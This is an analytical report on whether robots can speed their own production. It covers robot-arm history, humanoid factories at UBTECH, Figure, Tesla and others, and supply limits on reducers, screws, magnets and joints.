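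In October 2023, Yaskawa, another large Japanese maker, could build 5,400 robots a month. That month it announced a plant in Kitakyushu that would make robots from the motor components onward. Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production* (2023) gave the cost as about 20 billion yen and the planned opening as 2025. The plant was to raise Yaskawa's capacity by half, to about 8,100 robots a month, which works out to roughly 620,000 yen for each robot added to its yearly capacity.

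### Why growth stayed slow

Yearly production of robot arms and the stock of them both now double about every eight years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots Now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the stock grew 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million. FANUC's own production has doubled only a little faster, about every six years. It rose from about 90 arms a month in 1983 to 8,000 in the early 2020s, which is between six and seven doublings.

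A shortage of robot workers cannot explain this. Anderson counted just over 2,700 robots in the 20 factories at FANUC's main site in 2014, and by the next year the company had made 400,000 in total. Even allowing for robots at its other sites and older ones that customers had scrapped, probably only a percent or two of FANUC's working arms were making FANUC products. The 2,700 were also less than a month's output. FANUC could easily have put several times as many robots into its plants, given suitable work for them and buyers for what they made.

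Robot makers had too few buyers for most of the period. Kawasaki, which built Japan's first industrial robot in 1969, needed nine years to sell 500 robots and another two to sell the next 500, according to Kawasaki Robotics' *A Project to Make Japan's First Domestically Produced Robot*. Each robot cost 12 million yen, or 400 times a graduate's starting monthly salary. *Fortune* reported that in the mid-1980s cutbacks at General Motors helped reduce FANUC's sales by 29 percent in one year, and that FANUC's American joint venture laid off 220 of its 700 employees.

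A longer slump followed. *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (Kodaira, 2024), a history by a former Mitsubishi Electric robot engineer, shows that Japanese production peaked at 71,000 robots in 1990, just before the country's economic bubble burst. Manufacturers who had been eager to find uses for robots now wanted proof that each one would pay for itself. Output stagnated for about two decades, though it sometimes exceeded its 1990 peak. Japanese makers could evidently expand much faster than they usually did. When Chinese demand surged, they increased production from 120,000 robots in 2014 to 210,000 in 2017, a pace that would double output in less than four years.

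Demand is not the main limit now. JARA's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026) reports that members of the Japan Robot Association received orders for 67,003 machines between July and September 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier, but made only 51,414, an increase of 8 percent. The count includes machines that place components on circuit boards. One quarter is too short to judge how quickly the makers can respond, but even with highly automated plants, they clearly have not been able to raise output at will.

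### The price of an arm and the price of a system

Freitas and Merkle describe the loop people hoped for with robot arms, in which robots would make robots cheaper, lower prices would open up new uses, and the extra demand would pay for more automation. Unlike the loop in the labour equation, this one depends on price, and it is weak if the arm is a small part of what the customer pays for.

According to Kodaira, a complete robot system costs 3 to 20 times as much as the robot arm alone. The rest goes on grippers, part feeders, safety equipment and engineering. Halving the price of the arm would make the system only 2.5 to 17 percent cheaper. If a system costs ten times as much as its arm, halving the arm's price would raise sales by only about 11 percent, even if buyers responded strongly, with each 1 percent cut in the system's price raising sales by 2 percent.

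Much of the remaining cost is human work. Kodaira calls the industrial robot a half-finished product because it has no definite value until a systems integrator builds it into a production line. The integrator has to understand the customer's manufacturing process, ideally as well as the customer does. Two integrators can get very different results from the same arm. Robot makers cannot increase the number of integrators by automating their own plants.

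In 1987 FANUC's robots slightly outnumbered its production workers, who made up only about 400 of its 1,700 employees. Most of the others were research engineers, administrators and salespeople. Replacing every production worker would have eliminated only about a quarter of the company's jobs.

Each new task also needed new programming. The first robots replayed movements that a person had guided them through. Later ones ran programs, but Kodaira explains that engineers still had to teach them positions on site, because the arms were imprecise and their errors varied from one arm to the next. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Programmable Automation Technologies* (1984) listed cumbersome programming languages among the obstacles to automation, along with organisational barriers such as the divide between design and manufacturing engineers. It concluded that the technology was already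 good enough for most near-term uses and that manufacturers had only begun to use it. It correctly predicted that nearly unmanned factories would not be widespread before 2000.

These explanations overlap, because programming and integration account for much of the high cost of systems, and high system prices limit demand. They also help explain why arms sold mainly to companies that could spread the engineering costs over long production runs. Car and electronics makers bought 58 percent of the world's industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, according to Kodaira's figures.

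### What a general-purpose robot would change

A robot that could learn a new job from a demonstration or a spoken instruction would remove most of the programming. If it could also find parts that were slightly out of place, it would need fewer feeders and fixtures. The robot's price would matter much more. If setup cost only a fifth of the purchase price, halving that price would cut the buyer's total cost by 42 percent, compared with 5 percent when the whole system costs ten times as much as the arm. The price loop that was too weak for robot arms might then have a large effect.

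Such robots could also switch jobs, so their maker could move them to whichever part of its plant was short of labour. With good enough hands, they might put together products designed for people to assemble, without the redesign that FANUC's motors needed, and clear the jams that still require people on otherwise unmanned lines.

A robot that builds robots need not look like a person. In 2024, Kodaira knew of no factory that used humanoids and saw no industrial job that justified the cost of a human shape. Humanoids have since entered factories, but ordinary arms have also become more flexible. Cameras and force sensors let them correct their own movements, and engineers can now write much of a program in simulation before the robot arrives.

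Some engineering would remain, because someone would still have to decide how to make a product and lay out the line. A more capable robot would also not protect its maker from a slump like that of the 1990s, when Japanese manufacturers cut spending on all kinds of equipment. But the maker could sell it to many more industries, and would then depend less on the investment plans of car and electronics companies.

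## Humanoids in humanoid factories

Humanoids now work in some of the plants that make them. They mostly carry, stack and sort parts, while people and fixed machines do the assembly. Some makers have raised their production rates more than twentyfold within months, but little, if any, of that growth came from humanoid labour.

### Carrying and stacking

UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026), the plant can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and finish one every ten minutes. UBTECH advertises the plant as "robots building robots". According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), two of UBTECH's own models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, work with human staff there, stacking and unstacking goods on pallets, loading them and carrying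 them around the plant.

Final assembly relies on other equipment. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) lists collaborative robot arms, power-assisted manipulators and workbenches that rotate 360 degrees. A power-assisted manipulator takes the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place. Driverless forklifts and carts connect assembly, testing and storage, and software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules orders and sends out materials. Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests. At a rate of one robot every ten minutes, the plant needs room to test at least 24 at once.

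Neither Gasgoo nor 曹 gives the number of humanoids working in Liuzhou or their share of the labour. They describe partial automation, in which humanoids move some of the materials and driverless vehicles move much of the rest.

The line is also far faster than UBTECH's recent sales require. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or less than a year of single shifts. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the Liuzhou line could build that many in about four weeks. UBTECH expects to need the capacity soon, but it has given different timetables. A UBTECH press release on the Walker S2 gives a target capacity of 5,000 industrial humanoids a year in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027. The company told the Financial Times in January that it aimed to produce 10,000 by the end of 2026.

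The American-Norwegian company 1X uses its NEO humanoids in a similar way at its plant in Hayward, California. Humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*, a second-hand account of a factory tour, describes NEOs that carry bins of gears and pulleys, sort parts and move materials between areas. Automated equipment winds the copper coils for the motors and welds the battery packs. Workers put the outer covers and soft suit on each robot and do the final inspection. More than 200 people work at the plant, and 1X hopes its robots will take over more general duties so that the workers can concentrate on complex work.

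Both companies started their humanoids on jobs suited to a slow and somewhat unreliable robot. A robot can bring a bin of gears to a workstation half an hour early, and if it drops the bin, assembly can continue with the parts already there. But a robot that falls behind on the assembly line delays every station after it.

### Figure's promise and its production ramp

Figure, another Californian company, set a more ambitious goal. In *BotQ*, its March 2025 announcement of the plant of that name, it promised that humanoids would help build other humanoids there before the end of the year. They would assemble key components and carry parts between stations, which would save the company from installing conveyor belts. The first production lines would be able to make up to 12,000 robots a year.

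The same announcement shows that Figure gave much of the work to simpler machines or removed it altogether. An automatic dispenser greases the gearboxes because it is more accurate than a person with a grease gun. A robot picks up, scans and tests every battery cell because it is far faster than a person. For its third model, Figure 03, the company reduced the number of parts and replaced much of the slow machining with casting, moulding and stamping. Parts that used to spend more than a week on a computer-controlled machine tool now take less than 20 seconds to make, using expensive steel moulds and no humanoids.

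By April 2026, Figure reported in *Ramping Figure 03 Production* that it had raised production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It described low yields and long cycle times as the largest challenge. In response, it checked hundreds of suppliers against its inspection criteria, set up more than 50 inspection points along the lines and wrote its own software to run more than 150 networked workstations. First-pass yield, the share of units that pass inspection without rework, rose above 80 percent at the end of the line and reached 99.3 percent on the battery line.

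Figure probably reached its rate of one robot an hour late in the 120-day period, or kept it up for only part of each day. The company wrote that it had demonstrated the hourly cycle time, and it had delivered just over 350 Figure 03s in total. If production had grown at a steady percentage rate from 1 to 24 robots a day over those 120 days, it would have made about 870.

It is unclear whether humanoids contributed. Humanoid Intel's *Figure AI's BotQ Is Now Building One Humanoid Per Hour* states that Figure 03 robots are helping to build more Figure 03s. Figure's own report lists the uses of the finished robots as research and development, data collection, housework trials and commercial applications, and does not mention any work on the production line. If Figure had kept its promise of humanoids building humanoids, it would have had good reason to say so in a report about its factory.

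Fortune (2025) gives an earlier reason for caution about Figure's announcements. Its April 2025 article compared what the company's founder, Brett Adcock, had publicised about Figure's work for BMW with BMW's own description. BMW's spokesperson said that a single Figure robot was doing one limited chore during production hours. The partnership has since continued. Torka, writing for BMW, calls the deployment of the older Figure 02 at the Spartanburg plant in South Carolina successful and announces that Figure 03 will start there on sequencing, which means picking out different parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* adds that the robot also pulls the heavy cart that holds the parts.

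### Fast growth at PrimeBOT and Leju

PrimeBOT, which makes small companion robots for the home, grew even faster than Figure. According to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026), its daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, doubling about every eight days. PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks, an average of about 357 a day, which exceeds that capacity. The 240 may cover only one line or an earlier date.

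Such robots probably did none of this work themselves. Such a fast increase in production shows that a maker with a simple enough product and a ready supply of parts can expand assembly within weeks, at least from a very small base.

In Foshan, Leju Robotics and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision have opened a line that can make more than 10,000 humanoids a year, one every 30 minutes. Qiu (2026) reports in *Automated humanoids production line in place* that 92 percent of the line's "key processes" are automated. Machines guided by cameras and force sensors do much of the precise work, keeping errors in the transmission parts within 0.02 millimetres.

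By its reported figure, this is the most automated of the humanoid lines, but it still needs people. It appears to be the line at the DF Primo plant, which employs technicians for assembly and testing. The 92 percent figure is the share of key processes that are automated, and some processes take far longer than others. If the remaining 8 percent took half the working hours before automation, automating the rest would only have halved the labour. The figure also excludes an unknown number of minor steps, many of which people may do by hand. The automation Qiu describes consists of fixed machines and driverless carts, with no humanoids.

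### Tesla's problem with hands

Tesla has the largest plans of any humanoid maker. It is building Optimus on a converted car line in Fremont, California, and eventually wants to make about 20,000 a week, or a million a year. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that output had risen from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August (summarised in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Managers hoped to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year. To get there, Tesla moved workers and engineers over from its car lines.

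The hands are holding back production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Each hand and forearm contains more than 100 screws and other small parts that people have to assemble manually, according to Gil (2026), in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*. If each part takes half a minute, the two hands and forearms need about 100 minutes of work. At Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week, assembling the hands and forearms alone would occupy more than 800 people full time.

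At several stations, including those for hands and joints, the automated equipment doesn't always line parts up precisely, so more robots need repairs when they come off the line. Finger joints can tolerate very little misalignment, less than a car's door panels can. Suppliers have also struggled to maintain quality as volumes rise.

Even when a hand is assembled correctly, it wears out too soon under steady work, and Tesla has had trouble with unreliable touch sensors. In next year's model, Tesla plans to put the sensors in a replaceable "sensing glove", so that a worker can change the glove instead of the whole hand.

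Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed much of this on an investor call in October. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk agreed the hand was the main difficulty, because fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they don't heal as skin does. A Tesla engineer added that the custom gears were not yet reliable enough, and Musk said Tesla had to make sure the robot wouldn't wear out after a month of use.

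Durability matters to the production loop because a robot must last long enough to do as much work as it took to build. With the round numbers from the labour equation, a robot takes 1,000 human hours to make and does about 200 human hours of work a month, so it would have to last about five months to break even. If robots lasted only a month, the stock could never replace itself, even if they all worked in robot factories.

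For now, Tesla keeps most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection. Those that work in its factories do simple, repetitive jobs in closely supervised areas, and they need several days to learn a basic new task. Gil does not mention any of them building other Optimus robots.

Tesla had expected to be much further along. In 2024, Musk predicted that a thousand or more robots would be working in Tesla's factories by 2025 (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). In January 2025, he predicted that the company would build roughly 10,000 by the end of that year. He now expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. Tesla has installed the "vast majority" of its million-a-year production line, according to Owens (2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*), but Musk said reaching that rate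 would take "a year, maybe longer". The target for large-scale production is the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

### How well humanoids do factory work

UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, says the Walker S2 is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). A person also has to change the robot's hands when it switches to a different kind of task. UBTECH hoped to solve this in 2026 with a hand that can do several jobs.

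A slow robot can still do a useful amount of work if it runs long enough. The Walker S2 changes its own batteries and can operate almost continuously, according to MERICS. At 30 to 50 percent of human speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in 6 to 10 hours, or roughly one shift. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that UBTECH's 2027 target of 80 percent of human speed might be enough for factories because robots need no breaks or holidays. At that speed, 20 hours of work would equal two human shifts.

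However, long hours do not help on a line with a fixed pace. If each station has ten minutes, a robot working at 30 to 50 percent of human speed takes 20 to 33 minutes for the same job, so the plant would need two to four parallel stations wherever robots replaced one person. This requires more floor space, tools and robots, which is another reason to start robots on carrying and stacking.

Tam's range also applies only to jobs that the robot can do. In the labour equation, e should be an average over all the work, including tasks at which the robot's efficiency is zero. If Walkers could do a fifth of the work in an assembly hall at half human speed and none of the rest, they could free up at most a fifth of the workers, however many Walkers were added.

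Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its AI models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success on production lines, in a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz. This is strong evidence that humanoids can handle varied parts in a real plant. The success rate gives little information about speed, though, and a 96 percent rate has different implications for packing than for assembly.

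A robot that fails to pick up a part can usually try again. If it succeeds 96 percent of the time, notices every failure and retries once with the same odds, its success rate rises to 99.8 percent. In assembly, a mistake may stay hidden inside the product, and the success rates of the steps multiply. If a humanoid takes 50 steps to assemble and each goes right 96 percent of the time, only 13 percent of the finished robots will have no faults. Matching Figure's first-pass yield of 80 percent would require a success rate of about 99.6 percent at every step. With 100 small parts in a hand, each would have to be fitted correctly 99.99 percent of the time for 99 percent of hands to have no faults. Inspection during assembly makes the requirement less strict, but each fault it catches creates more work.

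Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts* reports that Figure said in a post on X that its robots had worked full eight-hour factory shifts without human intervention and at human performance levels. If that holds for ordinary factory jobs, Figure is well ahead of where UBTECH was in January. But one well-chosen task in a company demonstration is weak evidence that the robots could do the hundreds of different tasks involved in building a humanoid.

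Orders are not much better evidence. Tam said manufacturers were racing to buy humanoids to keep up with competitors. Airbus, one of UBTECH's customers, said its project was at a "very early concept testing phase".

### How many hours of assembly there are to replace

The amount of labour that assembly robots could save depends on how many hours people spend on each humanoid. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 operators. If each operator works 2,000 hours a year, that is 8 to 24 hours per humanoid.

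Plans for smaller plants involve more workers per robot produced. Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, planned to employ about 500 people at a plant with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. If 1X could reach its planned 10,000 a year in Hayward with its current 200 people, its ratio of workers to robots would fall between Agility's and that of the larger plants.

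| Source of the estimate | Workers | Robots per year | Hours per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, low | 40,000 | 10 million | 8 |
| Denain and Rivière, high | 120,000 | 10 million | 24 |
| 1X, present staff and planned output | 200 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Agility, planned staff and capacity | 500 | 10,000 | 100 |

As a rough check, each robot would take 150 hours of labor if Figure's plant had one person at each of its 150 workstations and finished a robot every hour. The true number could be higher or lower, because some stations may need no one and others may need several people. The estimate also includes assembling actuators and batteries, which other makers may buy ready-made.

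These numbers measure somewhat different things. Agility's 500 staff probably include managers, engineers and warehouse workers, whereas Denain and Rivière count only operators. Scale also explains part of the gap, since a plant that makes millions of robots can afford special machines that a plant making 10,000 cannot. FANUC's 1981 plant needed between 50 and 190 hours per robot arm, so Agility's 100 hours would be normal for a young industry.

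Denain and Rivière's range is more relevant to rapid growth, because the production loop would matter most when the industry is large. By then, makers will probably have cut assembly to a day or two of work per robot through better design and ordinary automation, which would leave less labour for humanoids to replace.

### What robots on the assembly line could add

It would take very few robots to do all of this work. Making ten million humanoids a year would require 80 to 240 million hours of assembly. If each robot replaces 2,500 of those hours a year, as in the earlier examples, 32,000 to 96,000 capable robots would be enough, and the industry would make that many in one to four days. At Agility's 100 hours per robot, a plant that makes 10,000 a year would need 400 of them, or about two weeks of its output.

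The gain in production would be equally modest. Suppose again that a humanoid takes 1,000 hours of human labour in all and that labour is the only limit. If robots did the 8 to 24 hours of assembly and the displaced workers moved to other jobs in the supply chain, production would rise by 1 to 2.5 percent. With 100 hours of assembly, it would rise by 11 percent. These are one-time gains. Once robots do all the assembly, adding more of them to the assembly line does not raise production, and the industry again grows only as fast as the rest of its supply chain allows.

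Automating assembly would not make robots much cheaper either. At a labour cost of $30 an hour, 8 to 24 hours of assembly cost $240 to $720, or at most 2.4 percent of the average humanoid's price of just under $30,000. Even 100 hours would be only 10 percent of the price, and less in China, where wages are lower. The robots that replaced the workers would also cost money to buy and maintain.

Assembly robots could help more by running a plant at night. The Liuzhou line takes about 1,700 of the year's 8,760 hours to make 10,000 robots. If humanoids could run it at half speed for the remaining hours, they would add roughly 21,000 robots a year. This would triple the plant's output without the wait for new buildings or equipment, though maintenance and breakdowns would reduce the gain somewhat. People can work night shifts too, so the advantage is greatest where workers are scarce or night work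 is expensive.

Robots could also make it easier to expand production quickly. A new plant has to recruit and train human operators, but once one robot has learned a job, manufacturers can copy its software to thousands of others. This will work only if the robots learn reliably, which Tesla's do not yet do, and if plants are similar enough for the same skills to work in each.

A line running day and night would still need three times as many actuators, batteries and hands. Robot makers already struggle to get enough good parts at much lower volumes. Figure had to improve its suppliers' quality before it could raise output, and Tesla's suppliers are having trouble at several hundred robots a week.

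## Making the components

Actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Their scarcest components are hardened steel gears and screws, accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. A factory's output of these components depends mostly on how many suitable machines it has and how well its engineers have set them up. Adding workers, human or robotic, would raise output at only a few steps.

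### How many humanoids the present supply allows

For each part, Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids the world could make a year if robot makers got all of that part's current output. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs 6, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids.

| Reducer type | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
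|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Reducers would run out before other parts. There are enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million humanoids a year, enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. The scarcest part limits output, so the number of humanoids that can be built depends on the supply of reducers. The actual limit is lower than the total supply would allow, because makers of robot arms and machine tools need reducers too.

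At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, humanoid makers ship about 64,000 machines a year, an eighth of the ceiling set by reducer supply. If production keeps doubling every six months, it will reach that ceiling in a year and a half. Given present expansion plans, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If demand for robots rose suddenly and sharply, they think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. At the current growth rate of humanoid production, however, each doubling of reducer supply would postpone the shortage by only six months.

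The strain wave figure may be too high. The consultancy CIC puts China's shipments at 1.4 million in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. The Post-Journal's *SKF eyes role in humanoid robotics business* (2026) reports that Leaderdrive, the largest Chinese maker, has an estimated 30 to 40 percent of that market, so it probably sells around half a million a year. The world leader, Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan, has 4.4 times Leaderdrive's revenue, so it would sell only about 2 million even if its reducers were no more expensive. The two biggest suppliers would then make less than 3 million between them, and the other 9 million are hard to explain unless the larger figure includes simpler gears. World output of 4 million would be enough for about 330,000 humanoids and would make strain wave reducers the scarcest type. McKinsey considers them riskier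 than cycloidal reducers, which have more uses elsewhere in industry.

CIC expects Chinese reducer shipments to reach 20.7 million in 2030, with the share going to humanoids rising from 11 to 82 percent. At 12 reducers per robot, that share would be enough for 1.4 million humanoids. The forecast appeared in coverage of a reducer maker's stock-market listing, where forecasts tend to be optimistic, but it agrees well with the lower end of Denain and Rivière's range for 2030.

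Dexterous hands could use up much of the extra supply. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey, though Denain and Rivière count about 100 in the hands. Adding the hands multiplies the number of actuators by 2.8 or 4.6, depending on the count. If the number of reducers per robot tripled, the present supply of planetary reducers would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids, and the expanded supply after a demand shock would be enough for 1.7 to 5 million instead of 5 to 15 million. Robot hands often contain miniature planetary gears, according to EMAG's *Planetary Gearboxes Manufacturing of planetary gears for humanoid robots*, and factories equipped to make hip and shoulder gears may not be able to switch to such small ones.

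Denain and Rivière doubt that this will slow the industry much at first. Warehouses and light manufacturing can often manage with simpler hands, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Building robots could be more demanding. A robot with grippers can carry bins of gears, but it might need much better hands to assemble another robot's fingers. If so, each robot able to build robots would use more of the scarcest parts.

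### Reducers

The main part of a strain wave reducer is a thin steel cup, the flexspline, with teeth around the outside of its rim. An oval cam inside the cup presses the rim against a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the cam must turn 100 times to turn the cup once.

*Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers* describes how to make a flexspline, the toothed steel cup in a harmonic reducer. It comes from EMAG, a German machine-tool maker that sells equipment for this work. A lathe turns a steel blank to roughly the right shape. A furnace hardens the steel, liquid nitrogen chills it, and gentler heating makes it less brittle. Another lathe finishes the surfaces, an oil bath relieves the stresses in the metal, and a honing machine smooths the bore. Next, a hobbing machine, which has a rotating cutter, cuts the 100 to 400 teeth. The cup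 then needs deburring and cleaning.

The wall of the cup is less than a millimetre thick, so even a light grip can bend it and spoil the teeth. EMAG's machines hold it from the inside with a hydraulic mandrel that expands evenly and runs true to within 3 to 5 micrometres. If an earlier step leaves the wall slightly thicker on one side, the cup stretches unevenly on the mandrel and the teeth come out wrong.

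Furnaces and hobbing machines limit how fast the cups can be made, and skill determines how many pass inspection. A capable robot could load blanks and carry trays between machines, but it could not make the steel harden faster.

In a planetary reducer, several small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. One stage gives a smaller reduction than a strain wave gear but can carry heavier loads. A hobbing machine cuts the teeth, a furnace hardens their surfaces, and a grinding machine gives them their final shape. Machine time is again the main limit, but a better process can reduce it. For the oval cam of a strain wave reducer, milling the outline before grinding it takes 30 to 40 percent less machine time than grinding alone, according to EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots*. A factory limited by that step could make 43 to 67 percent more cams on the same number of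 machines.

In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins, and the disc advances by one lobe with each turn of the shaft. Junker, which makes grinding machines, says the parts of cycloidal, planetary and strain wave drives need grinding for accuracy and quiet running. The number of grinders and the grinding time per part limit output here too.

Deburring gears, or removing the sharp edges left by the cutter, was still mostly done by hand when the German company Tec for Gears automated it, as Beckhoff's *Precise gear machining every second* (2024) describes. A humanoid robot could presumably learn to do this work, but the company's specialized machine is already fast enough to work directly in the production line.

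Assembling the gears also takes a lot of human work. No two parts are exactly alike, so technicians measure them and pair those whose errors offset each other. Buchholz and colleagues (2026) study this matching for worn gears, which are the hardest to match because one gear often deviates in several ways at once. Once instruments have measured the parts, software can choose the pairs, and a robot could fetch and assemble them. Each reducer then has to run on a test stand, so the factory would still need enough stands even if robots loaded them.

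Manufacturers could skip most of these steps for some gears by forging, moulding or pressing them from metal powder. Gear Solutions cautions, though, that most methods of making gears suit parts with light loads and modest accuracy. Such gears might be good enough for some finger joints but not for a hip.

### Planetary roller screws

A planetary roller screw is one of the precision screws that supply the straight push that moves a robot's limb. Threaded rollers between a central threaded shaft and a surrounding nut share the load over many lines of contact. The nut is the hardest part to make. EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* describes a typical nut for a robot as 150 millimetres long with a bore of only 20 millimetres.

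The nut starts as a forged or sawn blank. Two lathes shape it from either end, automatically taking each blank from a magazine and returning it. After a furnace has hardened the steel, a combined machine turns and grinds the outside, doing the work of three or four conventional machines. Another machine bores the inside and cuts most of the thread. It supports the boring tool at both ends, because an ordinary tool reaching that far into a narrow hole would bend and vibrate. Finally, a thread grinder brings the spacing between neighbouring turns to within 2 micrometres of the target.

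The shaft needs a similar sequence. According to EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*, it goes through turning, deep drilling, hardening, two rounds of cylindrical grinding, and thread grinding. The shaft is hollow, and its thin end vibrates easily under the grinding wheel.

In a small workshop, one job in this sequence is done by hand. Long steel chips can wrap around the tool inside the bore, and a worker making a single nut can pull them out. That would take too long in large-scale production, so EMAG stands the nut upright and flushes the chips out from above with high-pressure fluid. This design change removed a task that might otherwise have been given to a robot.

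Faster loading would add little output either. IndustryArena's *Purely a matter of form* describes a grinder for ball screw nuts with two workpiece spindles, so it can load one nut while grinding another. Even on a simpler grinder, the gain would be small. If grinding took 20 minutes and changing the nut took one, a robot that changed it instantly would raise output by 5 percent. The gain would be larger in a factory that stops at night for lack of staff, but this doesn't require a humanoid, since robot arms have tended machines overnight at FANUC since 1981.

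Greater skill could raise output further. Leaderdrive (绿的谐波, 2026) told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in July that a new Chinese grinder achieves a yield of 80 percent on batches of high-precision screws. Raising that to 96 percent would produce a fifth more good screws without any new machines. To do so, engineers have to trace errors of a few micrometres back to heat, vibration, tool wear and earlier production steps.

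### Motors and magnets

Motors are much easier to scale up. A factory stamps thin sheets of electrical steel, stacks them, winds copper wire around them and fits the magnets, and machines can do most of this. FANUC had already automated much of its motor assembly in the 1980s. McKinsey considers motors a low-risk part because electric-car makers and other industries already buy them in huge numbers. According to company figures on Coinlive, the Chinese company Leisai delivered more than 120,000 motors designed to fit inside robot joints in 2025, over twenty times as many as the year before, and is building automated capacity for 2 million a year.

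The magnets in these motors are a greater concern. The strongest contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, along with iron and boron. Manufacturers grind the alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field and fuse it in a furnace, then cut, coat and magnetise the pieces. The work needs presses and furnaces more than workers. McKinsey estimates that China controls about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing and refining. China requires export licences, and changes to the rules have already disrupted supply. Musk has acknowledged that magnet shortages affected Optimus production.

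Permits may therefore limit how many robots a maker outside China can build, and more labour cannot replace a permit. Robots could help build and run magnet plants elsewhere, but only if those plants can get the refined metal. Chinese robot makers do not face this problem, which is one reason the production loop could start sooner in China.

### An automated line for robot joints

The best-documented case of automated component making is a production line that Eyou Robot Technology opened in Shanghai in January 2026. The Pudong government's *World's first automated robot joints production line launched in Pudong* (2026) describes how the line assembles, calibrates and tests joint modules, which are complete actuators in a single housing. The line starts from finished components, so it doesn't cut or grind gears.

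Eyou's earlier lines were semi-automated. Wang (2026) reports in *World’s First Automated Production Line for Humanoid Robot Joints Kicks Off Operation* that the company sold 30,000 joints in 2024 and 95,000 in 2025. The new line alone can make 100,000 a year. Wang puts the planned increase at 150,000 a year, while the Pudong government puts it at 300,000.

By March, the line was finishing a joint every 70 seconds, according to Gasgoo's *Crossing the Million-Unit Mark, Zeroing in on a 0.01% Yield Rate*. At that rate, it would reach its official capacity of 100,000 joints a year in about 1,900 hours, or one shift a day. Running without a break, it could make 450,000. Gasgoo's *Eyou Robot Technology Raises Over 200 Million Yuan* reports that Eyou later cut the time to 60 seconds for a joint with a strain wave reducer. The line could therefore make many more joints than its official capacity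 by also running at night, if enough reducers arrive.

Eyou's founder, Sun Zeju, told Gasgoo that a manual line could at best reduce defective joints to about 0.1 percent, and that the automated line aims for 0.01 percent. For a robot with 28 joints, this would cut the chance of at least one defective joint from 2.8 percent to 0.3 percent. A much larger share of joints fails tests inside the factory. Gasgoo's *Eyou Robot Joint Smart Manufacturing Base Settles in Xishan* put first-pass yield above 95 percent in April, and Eyou later reported a pass rate of 98 percent for the whole process, so at least one joint in fifty still needed rework or was scrapped.

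None of these accounts includes the number of workers before and after automation. Sun said the line had saved little money so far because materials and development still cost more than labour. Sun's reasons for building it were consistency and volume. Eyou planned to ship 400,000 joints in 2026 and later reported orders for 1.5 million.

Eyou is also planning 30 such lines in the city of Wuxi for 1 billion yuan. They would make 3 million joints a year, enough for roughly 107,000 robots with 28 joints each. The investment comes to about 330 yuan for each joint of yearly capacity, or around $1,400 per robot. Joint assembly evidently does not need to hold the industry back for long, since a company can copy a working line at moderate cost, but it is harder to expand production of the parts that go into the joints.

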